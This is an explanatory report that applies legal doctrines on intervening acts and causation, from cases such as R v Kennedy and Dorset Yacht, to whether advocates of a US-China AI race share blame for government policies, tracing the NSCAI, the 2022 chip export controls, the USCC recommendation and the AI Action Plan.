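# Intervening policy decisions and the responsibility of AI race advocates

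## What does it mean to say that a later decision breaks the chain?

In law and in much everyday moral thinking, a person who helps cause a harm may escape responsibility for it when someone else's free and informed decision comes between the act and the harm. Lawyers call a decision with this effect a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act", and say that it breaks the chain of causation. Courts developed the idea in cases about drugs, wounds and escaped prisoners. It also bears on people outside government who argued that the United States and China are in a race to build advanced AI, and whose arguments governments then took up.

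Suppose an essayist at a think tank writes that America must reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, before China does. A commission that advises Congress adopts the argument and recommends a crash programme. Officials fund it and tell the laboratories to hurry. Some years later, the rush leads to a serious accident. The essayist is a race author: someone outside the deciding body who publishes, testifies or advises in favour of a race framing, which presents AI development as a contest between the two countries that one side must win. The officials are the decision-makers, since only they had the power to adopt the policy. Is the essayist partly responsible for the accident, or are the officials solely responsible because they chose the policy?

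The question of whether a later decision breaks the chain comes up only if harm follows. The programme might do no harm, or might prevent a greater harm, and the essayist may have been right about China.

### Factual and proximate cause

Courts use causation to connect something that went wrong with someone who can answer for it. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law*, on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, explains that many legal systems do this in two stages. First, the court looks for a factual cause, meaning something that contributed to the result. The usual test is whether the result would have happened without it. If the officials would have launched the same programme without the essay, the essay fails this test.

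The but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it, fails when there are more causes than the result needed. If two arsonists independently set fires that converge on a house, and either fire alone would have burned it, then by this test neither arsonist caused the damage. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a criterion that avoids this problem: an act contributes to a result if it is a necessary member of at least one set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Each fire meets this criterion because it is necessary to a sufficient set that excludes the other fire.

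The refinement matters here because race advocates are seldom alone in making their case. Suppose five essays made the same argument in the same year, and any two of them would have been enough to persuade the commission. No single essay passes the simple test, because the other four would have been enough without it. But each is a necessary member of some sufficient pair, so each contributed.

The criterion may let in too much. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man who reminds a killer how much he hates his intended victim. If the killer already hated the victim enough, the reminder made no obvious difference, and Hart and Honoré were reluctant to call such encouragement straightforwardly causal. An essay that told officials what they already believed would be in a similar position.

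The second stage concerns proximate cause, a factual cause close enough to the result, or of the right kind, for the law to attach responsibility to it. Some contributions do not qualify because they were trivial or too indirect, and others because a later act intervened.

Lawyers disagree about whether this second stage concerns causation. The Supreme Court of Canada recently took a side in a negligence case, *Hemmings v Padmore*. Plaxton (2026), in *The dustbin of history?*, reports that all the judges wanted to drop the term "legal causation" because it is confusing. Two of them wrote that only the factual stage asks a strictly causal question, and that the rest is a normative inquiry into whether the connection is strong enough for liability. If they are right, someone who says "the officials broke the chain" is judging that the essayist should not have to answer for the accident, rather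 than describing something that happened between the essay and the accident, and must give separate reasons for that judgment.

### Free choices and abnormal events

Hart and Honoré disagreed. They thought the ordinary search for causes already contains something like the lawyers' distinctions, because people who ask what caused an event want an explanation, and an explanation picks out what was unusual. Oxygen is a factual cause of every house fire, yet nobody offers it as the cause. But if a laboratory keeps a room free of oxygen to protect a highly reactive material, and a fire starts after air leaks in, oxygen is a good answer.

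This sort of explanation traces the causes of a harm backwards and stops when it reaches a new and independent one, which can be an abnormal event or a free choice. If a man stabs someone who would survive if he reached hospital, but a bridge collapses under the ambulance and the victim drowns, the law is unlikely to hold the attacker responsible for the drowning. Similarly, if a police officer investigating a burglary steals the householder's wallet, the law is unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for that theft.

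In both cases the earlier wrongdoer plainly contributed to the result. The stabbing put the victim in the ambulance, and the burglary brought the officer to the house. A later decision can therefore break the chain even though the first act still contributed. On Hart and Honoré's account, the chain breaks where we stop tracing the explanation back because the later decision is a sufficient answer. An essay can likewise remain a factual cause of a policy and its consequences, even though people explain those consequences by pointing to the officials' decision.

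Their formula for free choices is narrower than the phrase "breaks the chain" suggests. A second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with the first. The formula rests on the autonomy doctrine, the view that the person who makes such a choice replaces the earlier person as the one responsible. The formula's conditions matter in the AI case. An author who drafts a bill with a senator's staff is closer to acting in concert than one whose essay the senator read.

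The encyclopedia entry collects critics' objections to this account. One is that looking for abnormalities shows how people talk about causes, which may differ from what causes are. Another is that adding a missing part to an explanation does not obviously remove an earlier part. A third is that calling the bridge's collapse "independent" of the stabbing seems to assume the answer, since the victim was on the bridge only because he had been stabbed.

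This third objection is stronger for advice than for bridges. The bridge might well have fallen that day whoever was on it. But an official who acts on an essay takes the policy's aim, and perhaps its wording, from it, so it is hard to see how the decision is independent of the essay.

Courts may limit causal responsibility by asking which later risks the first person ought to bear. Grossly incompetent rescues and medical treatment break the chain less readily than a collapsing bridge or a thieving detective. The entry suggests this is because a wrongdoer bears more of the risk of what he gives others a reason to do than of what he merely gives them an opportunity to do. AI race advocates give others reasons to act, so by this reasoning they bear more of the risk than the burglar, who only gave a dishonest officer an opportunity to steal. But the burglar and the man with the knife had already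 done something wrong before anyone else acted. Publishing an essay in good faith may not be wrong, and if it isn't, it is less clear why its author should bear the risk of what readers do with it.

### *R v Kennedy (No 2)*

English criminal law is much more lenient toward people who give others reasons to act. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided the leading case, *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, in 2007. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, reproduces the agreed facts. On 10 September 1996 Kennedy visited a room in the hostel where he lived. Marco Bosque was drinking there and wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back, and soon appeared to stop breathing. He was dead when doctors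 at the hospital examined him, and a court convicted Kennedy of manslaughter.

The charge required an unlawful act that caused the death. The prosecution relied on an 1861 statute that makes it a crime to administer a noxious thing to someone, to cause another person to administer it, or to cause the victim to take it. The prosecution conceded that it could not use the parts about causing, and Lord Bingham, giving the opinion of the House of Lords, explained why the concession was correct. He reasoned, in passages set out by the Court of Appeal in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as autonomous beings who decide for themselves how to act. One person therefore does not cause another to do something if the other makes a voluntary and informed decision to do it.

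Lord Bingham borrowed an illustration from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. One person may give another reasons to do something, urge them to do it, and tell them that it will pay or that it is their duty. This may make the other person much more likely to act, but it does not cause them to act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. The illustration closely fits an author who advocates an AI race and tells officials that winning is possible, profitable and a duty. Under this doctrine, the author's persuasiveness makes no difference to whether the author caused the officials' decision.

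That left the argument that Kennedy had himself administered the heroin by preparing the syringe and handing it over. The House rejected it because Bosque had a choice and knew what he was doing. A lower court had asked the House when a person who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely and voluntarily takes it and dies. The House answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

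Lord Bingham named exceptions to the rule for the young, for people who for any reason are not fully responsible for their actions, and for the vulnerable. He added duress and necessity, and deception and mistake. Nobody suggested that any of these applied to Bosque.

Hart and Honoré's formula and the list together show that a later act breaks the chain only if it is free, informed and deliberate. Duress or necessity can make an act unfree, and deception or mistake can make it uninformed. A deliberate act is one the person chose, not one done by accident or reflex. The person must also have the capacity to choose, which a child may lack even when nobody has threatened or lied to him.

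"Informed" has been the difficult word to apply, especially in the *Field* litigation. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, persuaded him to change his will, and supplied him with whisky, hoping it would kill him. Farquhar drank it while he also had a prescribed sedative in his system, and died in October 2015. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld Field's conviction for murder. It reasoned that Field's hidden purpose changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing, and compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

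A different panel of the Court of Appeal rejected the comparison in April 2026 and decided to quash the conviction. The swimmer went in because of the promise, but no evidence suggested that Farquhar was counting on Field's help when he drank the whisky, or that he felt in danger from it. The judges thought a murder charge would have been straightforward if the prosecution had proved that Field secretly gave him the sedative, intending him to drink on top of it and die, but the jury had not had to decide whether Field did so.

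The prosecution appealed, and the UK Supreme Court had to consider in *R v Field* (2026) whether *Kennedy* should stand. It unanimously dismissed the appeal in December 2026. According to Scottish Legal News (*Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*), the court held that *Kennedy* remains good law, and that a decision to drink or take a drug is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to kill.

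So the test depends on what the later person knew about the act and its dangers, and the prompter's private motive does not by itself make that person less informed. The officials' decision would still be informed if an essayist kept quiet about standing to make money from the crash programme, but it might not be if the essayist had invented figures about Chinese progress.

A prompter can remain responsible despite all this in two ways, the first of which is joint action. Lord Bingham allowed that two people could sometimes count as administering an injection together, and the Court of Appeal repeated the point in *R v Keen* (2008). Lisa Keen had bought and prepared heroin with a man who then injected himself, and the court quashed her manslaughter conviction. It contrasted her with another defendant, Byram, who by his own account had found the vein and laid the needle against the skin. The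 court had quashed Byram's conviction too, because he had pleaded guilty on a mistaken view of the law, but it thought a jury could properly have convicted him.

The second is complicity. Williams argued that the law of accomplices exists because instigators do not cause the crimes they urge. An accomplice encourages or helps the perpetrator and is liable through the perpetrator's crime. Kennedy avoided liability as an accomplice only because Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself. A man who pays for a killing is still guilty, however freely the killer chose. So even in criminal law, where the autonomy doctrine is strongest, a free choice by the second person can leave the first with a different kind of responsibility.

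### Negligence and the escaped trainees

Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for a wrong, gives later choices less weight. The standard example is the House of Lords' *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers took a group of trainees from a Borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The officers went to bed despite orders to keep the trainees under control. Seven trainees escaped that night, boarded a yacht and ran it into a second yacht, which they then boarded and damaged further. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office.

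One of the Home Office's arguments was close to the autonomy doctrine, which says that nobody is liable for a wrong done by another person of full age and capacity who is not their servant or acting on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness. He held that human action does not in itself break the chain, and that courts find every day that a defendant caused a loss despite someone's deliberate intervening act. For the chain to hold, the later act must have been "very likely to happen", and a foreseeable possibility is not enough. A man who buys a lottery ticket can foresee that he may win, but winning is not the probable result. If the later act was likely, it makes no difference whether it was innocent or criminal. No trial had yet taken place, so the House had to assume the facts, and on those facts Lord Reid thought the taking of a boat was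 just what the officers should have expected.

Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, found this move from foreseeability to likelihood startling, and pointed out that Lord Reid relied on only two of the many cases on intervening acts. One case in Lord Reid's speech, *Scott's Trustees v Moss* (1889), is closer to publishing than the cases about prisoners are. A Scottish promoter had advertised that a balloon would descend at some recreation grounds. It came down in a farmer's field nearby, and the crowd broke in and ruined the crops. The promoter said that he had not wanted the crowd and was not responsible for what outsiders did. The judges let the claim go forward because a crowd was the natural consequence of the advertisement. Like an essayist, the promoter had influenced the crowd by addressing the public, though he had also put on the show.

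Lord Reid's test can also protect defendants. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (Court of Appeal, 1981), a house owner claimed nearly £30,000 from a London council for damage and thefts by squatters. The official referee who first heard the case quoted Lord Reid and found the loss too remote to recover.

The two branches of law thus apply different tests to the same facts. Under *Kennedy*, a court asks whether the later person was a responsible adult who knew what he was doing, while under *Dorset Yacht* it asks what the earlier person should have expected. An official who understands the risks of a crash programme and orders it anyway meets the first test, so his decision breaks the chain and the author is no longer responsible. The second test, which comes from negligence law, is hardest on authors who were good at persuading. An author who spent two years briefing congressional staff to get the programme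 adopted could hardly claim to be surprised by its adoption, while the writer of an obscure post that somebody found later could.

The comparison overstates the case against the author in one respect. The Borstal officers had custody of the trainees and orders to control them, while an essayist has no such control over officials. Lord Reid also accepted that courts find a break in the chain more easily when the person who intervened was an adult.

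### Liability and blame

No court appears to have applied either rule to a race author, and this report uses the rules to assess moral blame. That affects how much the rules can show, because liability and blameworthiness can differ. Liability is a legal consequence, such as a duty to pay damages or to be punished, while blameworthiness is how much moral blame a person deserves. An employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness without having done anything wrong. Conversely, Lord Reid observed in the Dorset Yacht case that a person who comes upon a stranger in distress may have a moral duty to help, although it is not practicable to make that duty a legal one.

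Lord Bingham gave a further reason to be cautious about applying the rule in other settings. In *Kennedy*, where he was deciding whether a man who handed over a syringe was guilty of manslaughter, he wrote that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept to be mechanically applied" whatever the context. A critic who says that an essayist shares the blame for a policy is not seeking a criminal conviction, and may reasonably accept a looser connection than a criminal court would.

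Blame for an act also differs from blame for its results. Supplying heroin was an offence whether Bosque lived or died. Likewise, if the essayist exaggerated the evidence or ignored obvious dangers, that was a fault when the piece was published, even if no official ever read it. The officials' decision cannot undo that fault. It might remove the further blame for the accident, though people dispute whether it does so in morality as well as in an English criminal court.

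## How did AI race framings reach legislators and officials?

An official's decision can be a causal step between an author's work and a harm only if the official used something the author supplied. Here, "adoption" means that a decision-maker used an author's framing, wording or proposal in a law, an order or an official recommendation. The table lists types of evidence for adoption, roughly from strongest to weakest.

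| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | The drafter had the author's text, or one that came from it | Stock phrases recur without copying |
| Citation | The decision-maker knew of the work | Officials may cite a work to reject it, or to dress up a choice they had already made |
| Officials' own statements | What officials think moved them | Memory and self-interest colour such accounts |
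| Testimony and submissions | The argument reached the decision-maker | Officials hear many arguments they ignore |
| Staff movement | Someone who held a view gained a say in the decision | A new job brings new information and new orders |
| Sequence in time | Very little, though the wrong order rules influence out | Both events may have had the same cause |

### The National Security Commission on AI

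Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, one of the annual laws that set the Pentagon's budget and policy. Its 15 commissioners were technologists, security professionals, business executives and academics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was the chair. After two years of work, the commissioners voted in March 2021 to approve their final report, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

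The NSCAI commissioners saw AI as a contest. Their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and the *Final Report Executive Summary* asked the White House, the cabinet and Congress for the support needed "to win the AI era". Half the chapters of *The Final Report* come under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition", and one of them urges the country to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips. But the commissioners did not want a complete break with China. Jodi Xu Klein, covering the report for the *South China Morning Post*, quoted their view that the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology.

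Unlike essayists, the commissioners advised Congress at its request. They also attached an appendix of draft legislative language, which made their advice easy to use. Anyone looking for copied wording can compare those drafts with the defence acts that followed.

The clearest link on record is Section 247 of the defence act that President Biden signed on 27 December 2021, which cited the commission's recommendations and required the secretary of defense to respond to them. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) explains that the secretary had to tell Congress whether the Pentagon intended to implement each one, and to supply either a plan or a reason for refusing. Congress certainly took the report seriously, but it required only a response. Pentagon officials still had to accept each proposal, find money for it and carry it out.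 A critic who traces a harmful military programme back to the commission therefore has to account for at least two later decisions, one by Congress and one by the Pentagon.

The chip legislation is a weaker case, because some of it predates the commission's final report. Will Thomas, writing for the American Institute of Physics, noted that the defence act enacted on 1 January 2021 already contained the CHIPS for America Act, which promoted domestic chipmaking, and the National AI Initiative Act. The final report appeared two months later and cannot have prompted either. Biden signed the larger CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. That law fits the commission's call to revive American chip factories, but Congress had taken up the cause before the commission finished its report. The commission had also sent Congress interim recommendations, and crediting or blaming it for the earlier laws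 would require tracing the effect of those recommendations.

Recommendations from commissions of this kind are adopted often enough that commissioners can't treat adoption as a surprise. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, put the usual rate at about 31 percent of recommendations adopted in full for commissions that did not follow a disaster (FDD 2020). The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body on cybersecurity, was about to exceed that rate, with 25 of its 52 legislative proposals included in a single act. A commissioner can therefore foresee that Congress may adopt a given proposal. But if Lord Reid's test from the *Dorset Yacht* case applied to advisers, most recommendations would not meet it, because a one-in-three chance of adoption is well short of "very likely".

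### The October 2022 chip controls

The policy that observers most often trace to particular authors is the Biden administration's export controls, which restrict the sale of goods such as advanced chips to other countries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced licence requirements for sending China advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment. It restricted goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organisations already on the bureau's trade blacklist. It also required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China. Officials would, by default, reject most applications to export the newly controlled chips.

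*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, lists model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, among the exports that the administration restricted in October 2022. The rule did not cover weights, and its own summary lists chips, computers and manufacturing items. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on the weights of certain closed models on 13 January 2025, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, described that control as new. Anyone who relies on the mistaken account could blame the people who shaped the 2022 rule for a policy that came more than two years later.

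Officials explained the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design weapons, including nuclear ones, and monitor its citizens. They noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they cited an American intelligence assessment of its nuclear arsenal. They did not mention the commission when giving these reasons. So no citation or copied wording links the rule to a writer who framed AI as a race.

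Staff movements and former officials' later accounts to journalists connect AI race framings to legislators and officials. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, some anonymous. Several of the people it names had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes.

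Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Before that, Matheny was CSET's founding director and sat on the NSCAI, which called for allies to coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Chhabra co-wrote a February 2020 CSET report recommending that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms on which they sold leading AI chips to China. In April 2020, Khan co-wrote a paper supporting controls on chipmaking equipment. Buchanan argued that August that computing power was a key input to AI and that America was running out of time to restrain China's access to it. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the NSCAI's final report, helped with AI policy from the State Department.

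According to WIRED, this group began putting its ideas into practice. Chhabra and Matheny told Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls at the Commerce Department, over breakfast that they were planning something big. Several former officials credited the policy's success to Chhabra's skill and determination inside the bureaucracy. This is good evidence that people who had argued for controls helped bring them about. Evidence about staff moves is usually weaker, because it shows only that a person with certain opinions got a job.

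It is much weaker evidence that their papers shaped the policy, which eventually went further than some of the papers had. Khan had wanted to use controls on equipment to keep China reliant on democracies for its best chips. By 2021 some officials had decided that dependence was no longer enough, and that the United States should cut off the chips as well. Khan's paper did not propose the October rule. The change of mind happened inside the government, among people with new information and new powers.

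Their motives are even harder to establish. Some former officials told WIRED that AGI was explicitly on their minds. Others had worried about particular uses of AI, such as automated hacking or engineered bioweapons, and some had worries that did not directly concern AI, such as a supercomputer that helped to develop hypersonic missiles. The article does not say which named official held which view. Transformer adds that Matheny had once researched existential risk at Oxford. He may have promoted the controls because he feared China would build AGI first, but his old job doesn't show that he did. Advocating export controls also doesn't make someone a race author, because a person can want to keep chips from an army without believing that one country must win at AI.

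Other people made the final decision. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022. Estevez did not take office until that spring. The Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo then argued for a narrower list of goods than the White House wanted. In September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. This is the closest any official in this episode came to stating the race framing as policy, though we can't tell from his words where he got it.

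Some controls would probably have come anyway. According to WIRED, the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, extended American rules to foreign goods made with American technology, and worked with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Officials could justify these measures by older concerns about armies, human rights and fair trade. By the but-for test, the CSET authors may have changed the breadth and timing of the controls, but not whether there were any.

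The episode also fits the autonomy doctrine badly, because the doctrine assumes that one person writes and a different person decides. Once Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan joined the government, they were helping to make the decision, and they must answer as officials for what they did there. Biden gave his approval after they had written papers outside the White House and given advice inside it.

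### The "Manhattan Project-like" recommendation

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay about the approach of AGI. He argued that AI would decide the balance of power between states and that the free world's survival was at stake, and he called for a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and energy capacity to beat China. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, made a broadly similar proposal.

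In the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which moves a project's orders to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

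On the evidence below, Aschenbrenner's influence on the commissioners is only a reasonable guess, though many people have assumed that his essay led to the recommendation. The essay's timing and argument fit, but the recommendation names no author. The commissioners held six hearings that year, including one on emerging technologies, and heard 59 expert witnesses, so they could easily have met the idea elsewhere. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also weak evidence of his influence, because others had already made it. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". In 2023 *Politico* published Samuel Hammond's article "We need a Manhattan project for AI safety".

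The commissioners are easier to hold to account because they put their names to the text. One of them, Jacob Helberg, later became under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment. Transformer describes him as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company. The vote and the appointment are on record, but they don't show that Helberg wrote the AGI recommendation or has pursued it at the State Department.

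Congress did not create the crash programme to build AGI in the year that followed. Its December 2025 defence act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, which is a much smaller step.

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. In it, he declared that America was in a race for global technology dominance in AI and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to build an AI platform for research.

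Genesis came a year after the commissioners reported and made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project, but sequence and a stock comparison are the two weakest kinds of evidence that their proposal was adopted. The commissioners had asked for a programme to acquire AGI, whereas the stated purpose of Genesis was faster scientific discovery. The Department of Energy also has its own reason to mention the Manhattan Project, since its laboratories grew out of it. If Genesis one day contributed to an accident, a critic would need stronger evidence, such as a drafter's memo or a statement by an official, before blaming the commissioners for it. If Congress never funds the programme they proposed, no harm can come from it, and they could be at fault only for proposing it, if the proposal was a bad one.

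### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly uses the race framing. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes the tagline on the plan's cover, "Winning the Race". Transformer quotes the plan's opening statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction.

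It is hard to say whose framing they adopted, because many people had offered it to them. On the day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win "the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the officials drafting the Action Plan and invoked it in support of every proposal. People had also moved from industry into the White House. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all.

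Yet officials of both parties were already using the language of an AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an Axios report that background conversations with Biden's most senior officials always came back to China, and that the officials were trying to keep it from winning at AI.

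By the summer of 2025, the Action Plan's drafters could have picked up the race framing almost anywhere. The situation resembles the example of the five essays in the previous section, but with hundreds of sources. Without any one of these advertisements, essays or submissions, the plan would almost certainly still have opened with a race. Each may still count as a contributor under Hart and Honoré's looser criterion, but it is hard to blame one contributor among hundreds for much, at least when it comes to the slogan.

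According to Transformer, OpenAI used the rivalry with China to ask for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government, and looser copyright rules for training data. The plan promises to speed up infrastructure projects and government purchases of AI. Specific proposals are easier to trace than a slogan, so this overlap is better evidence of OpenAI's influence than the word "race" is. But it isn't proof, because many other companies wanted the same things.

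Officials who shared the framing also disagreed about what policies should follow from it. The plan calls for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, but that same summer the administration moved to let the chipmaker Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China.

### Who persuaded whom?

All this assumes that the framing travelled from authors to officials. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, the best-known critic of the race framing, thinks it largely did. In April 2026 he and three colleagues released *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race, and one of the co-authors based the Transformer article on it. *When the Chips Are Down* argues that the industry has used fear of China to win military contracts, fend off regulation and, for some companies, obtain export controls. Critics went further in an earlier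 passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, calling the race largely a fiction promoted almost entirely in the West, where the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

Transformer reports some telling evidence about advocates' motives. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. An official who looked into Altman's story about a Chinese AGI project concluded that it was a sales pitch. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, which invests in the chips, energy and data centres he had said the country needed. This doesn't show that he didn't believe what he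 wrote, and the article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. The article also discloses an interest of its own. Its publisher's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded CSET and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

Legislators and officials also shaped the framing themselves. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits, who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has military as well as civilian uses. Congress set up both commissions before either recommended anything about a race, and it told the USCC from the start to examine China as a security problem. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military on AI because of China's ambitions.

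American officials could also get the idea of an AI race from China's leaders, without an essayist suggesting it. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following year, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, Xi Jinping told an official study session that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies.

Influence in both directions weakens the case against the authors but does not eliminate it. If officials asked for advice or already held the view, an author who agreed with them looks more like someone who reminded a killer of a hatred he already felt. Commissioners who turned a general anxiety into a specific programme did more than reinforce an existing view.

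### Do race policies do harm?

Race advocates have harm to answer for only if race policies cause it, and people disagree about whether they will. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in detail that they will. They point out that the United States might lose the race. Racing could also lead to war, because each side would have trouble judging the other's strength, might hand more military decisions to machines, and could fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They think a deliberate preventive strike is unlikely for now, since superintelligence is still theoretical and both sides have nuclear weapons. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

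Their greatest fear is losing control of AI systems far more intelligent than people. Building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely, so a country that puts enormous value on finishing first will tend to give safety research less time, staff and money. It will also keep more secrets and find it harder to work with its rival on a danger that threatens both.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, or at least that it is publicly talking and acting as if it were. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a national AGI project would require. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about making models efficient, getting industry to use them and putting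 AI into physical machines. He acknowledged that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. Rendall and colleagues think that American race talk might push China into racing, in which case race authors would have helped to create the danger they warned about.

Bill Drexel defends the opposite view in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepts that the stakes call for the United States and China to cooperate, but doesn't believe they will. He rates the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium to low, and lower still on military norms, surveillance and human genetics. He considers China's weak safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk. If the two countries were nearly equal and China would not cooperate, he expects each would keep relaxing its standards to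 stay level. He therefore thinks it is safer for America to extend its lead as far as it can. Some fear that this would make AI development less responsible, but Drexel replies that the competition is "unavoidably already underway" and that there is no better option.

Aschenbrenner had made the related argument that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed too readily that China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, that China would submit to American terms afterwards, and that the US government would use its lead to make AI safe.

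Both sides agree that a close race encourages carelessness, but they disagree about what China would do if America held back. Drexel thinks restraint would give China the advantage, while his opponents think China might hold back too, or at least work with America on safety. Neither side can support its view from experience, because America has not tried holding back. A race author who studied the question and agreed with Drexel took a position that informed people hold, which should count in his favour even if he turns out to be wrong.

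The dispute over export controls is separate, though people often confuse the two. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), published two months after the rule, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, argued that the Biden administration had the scope, scale and timing broadly right. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate banking committee on 11 June 2026, Feith (2026) called computing power China's main chokepoint in the AI race and complained that recent policy had failed to protect the US advantage. By contrast, *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the controls largely a failure from the start and argues that losing the Chinese market will damage American security as well as companies.

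The controls may also have helped to create a new rival in China's openly shared AI models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks how these models grew as American restrictions tightened. This doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the growth, because China had favoured open-source AI before the controls. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were widely adopting Chinese open models, called this a security risk, and proposed to bar the models from federal contract work and build up American ones. If the restrictions did encourage the Chinese models, officials are now using the rivalry with China to justify fixing a side effect of an earlier policy.

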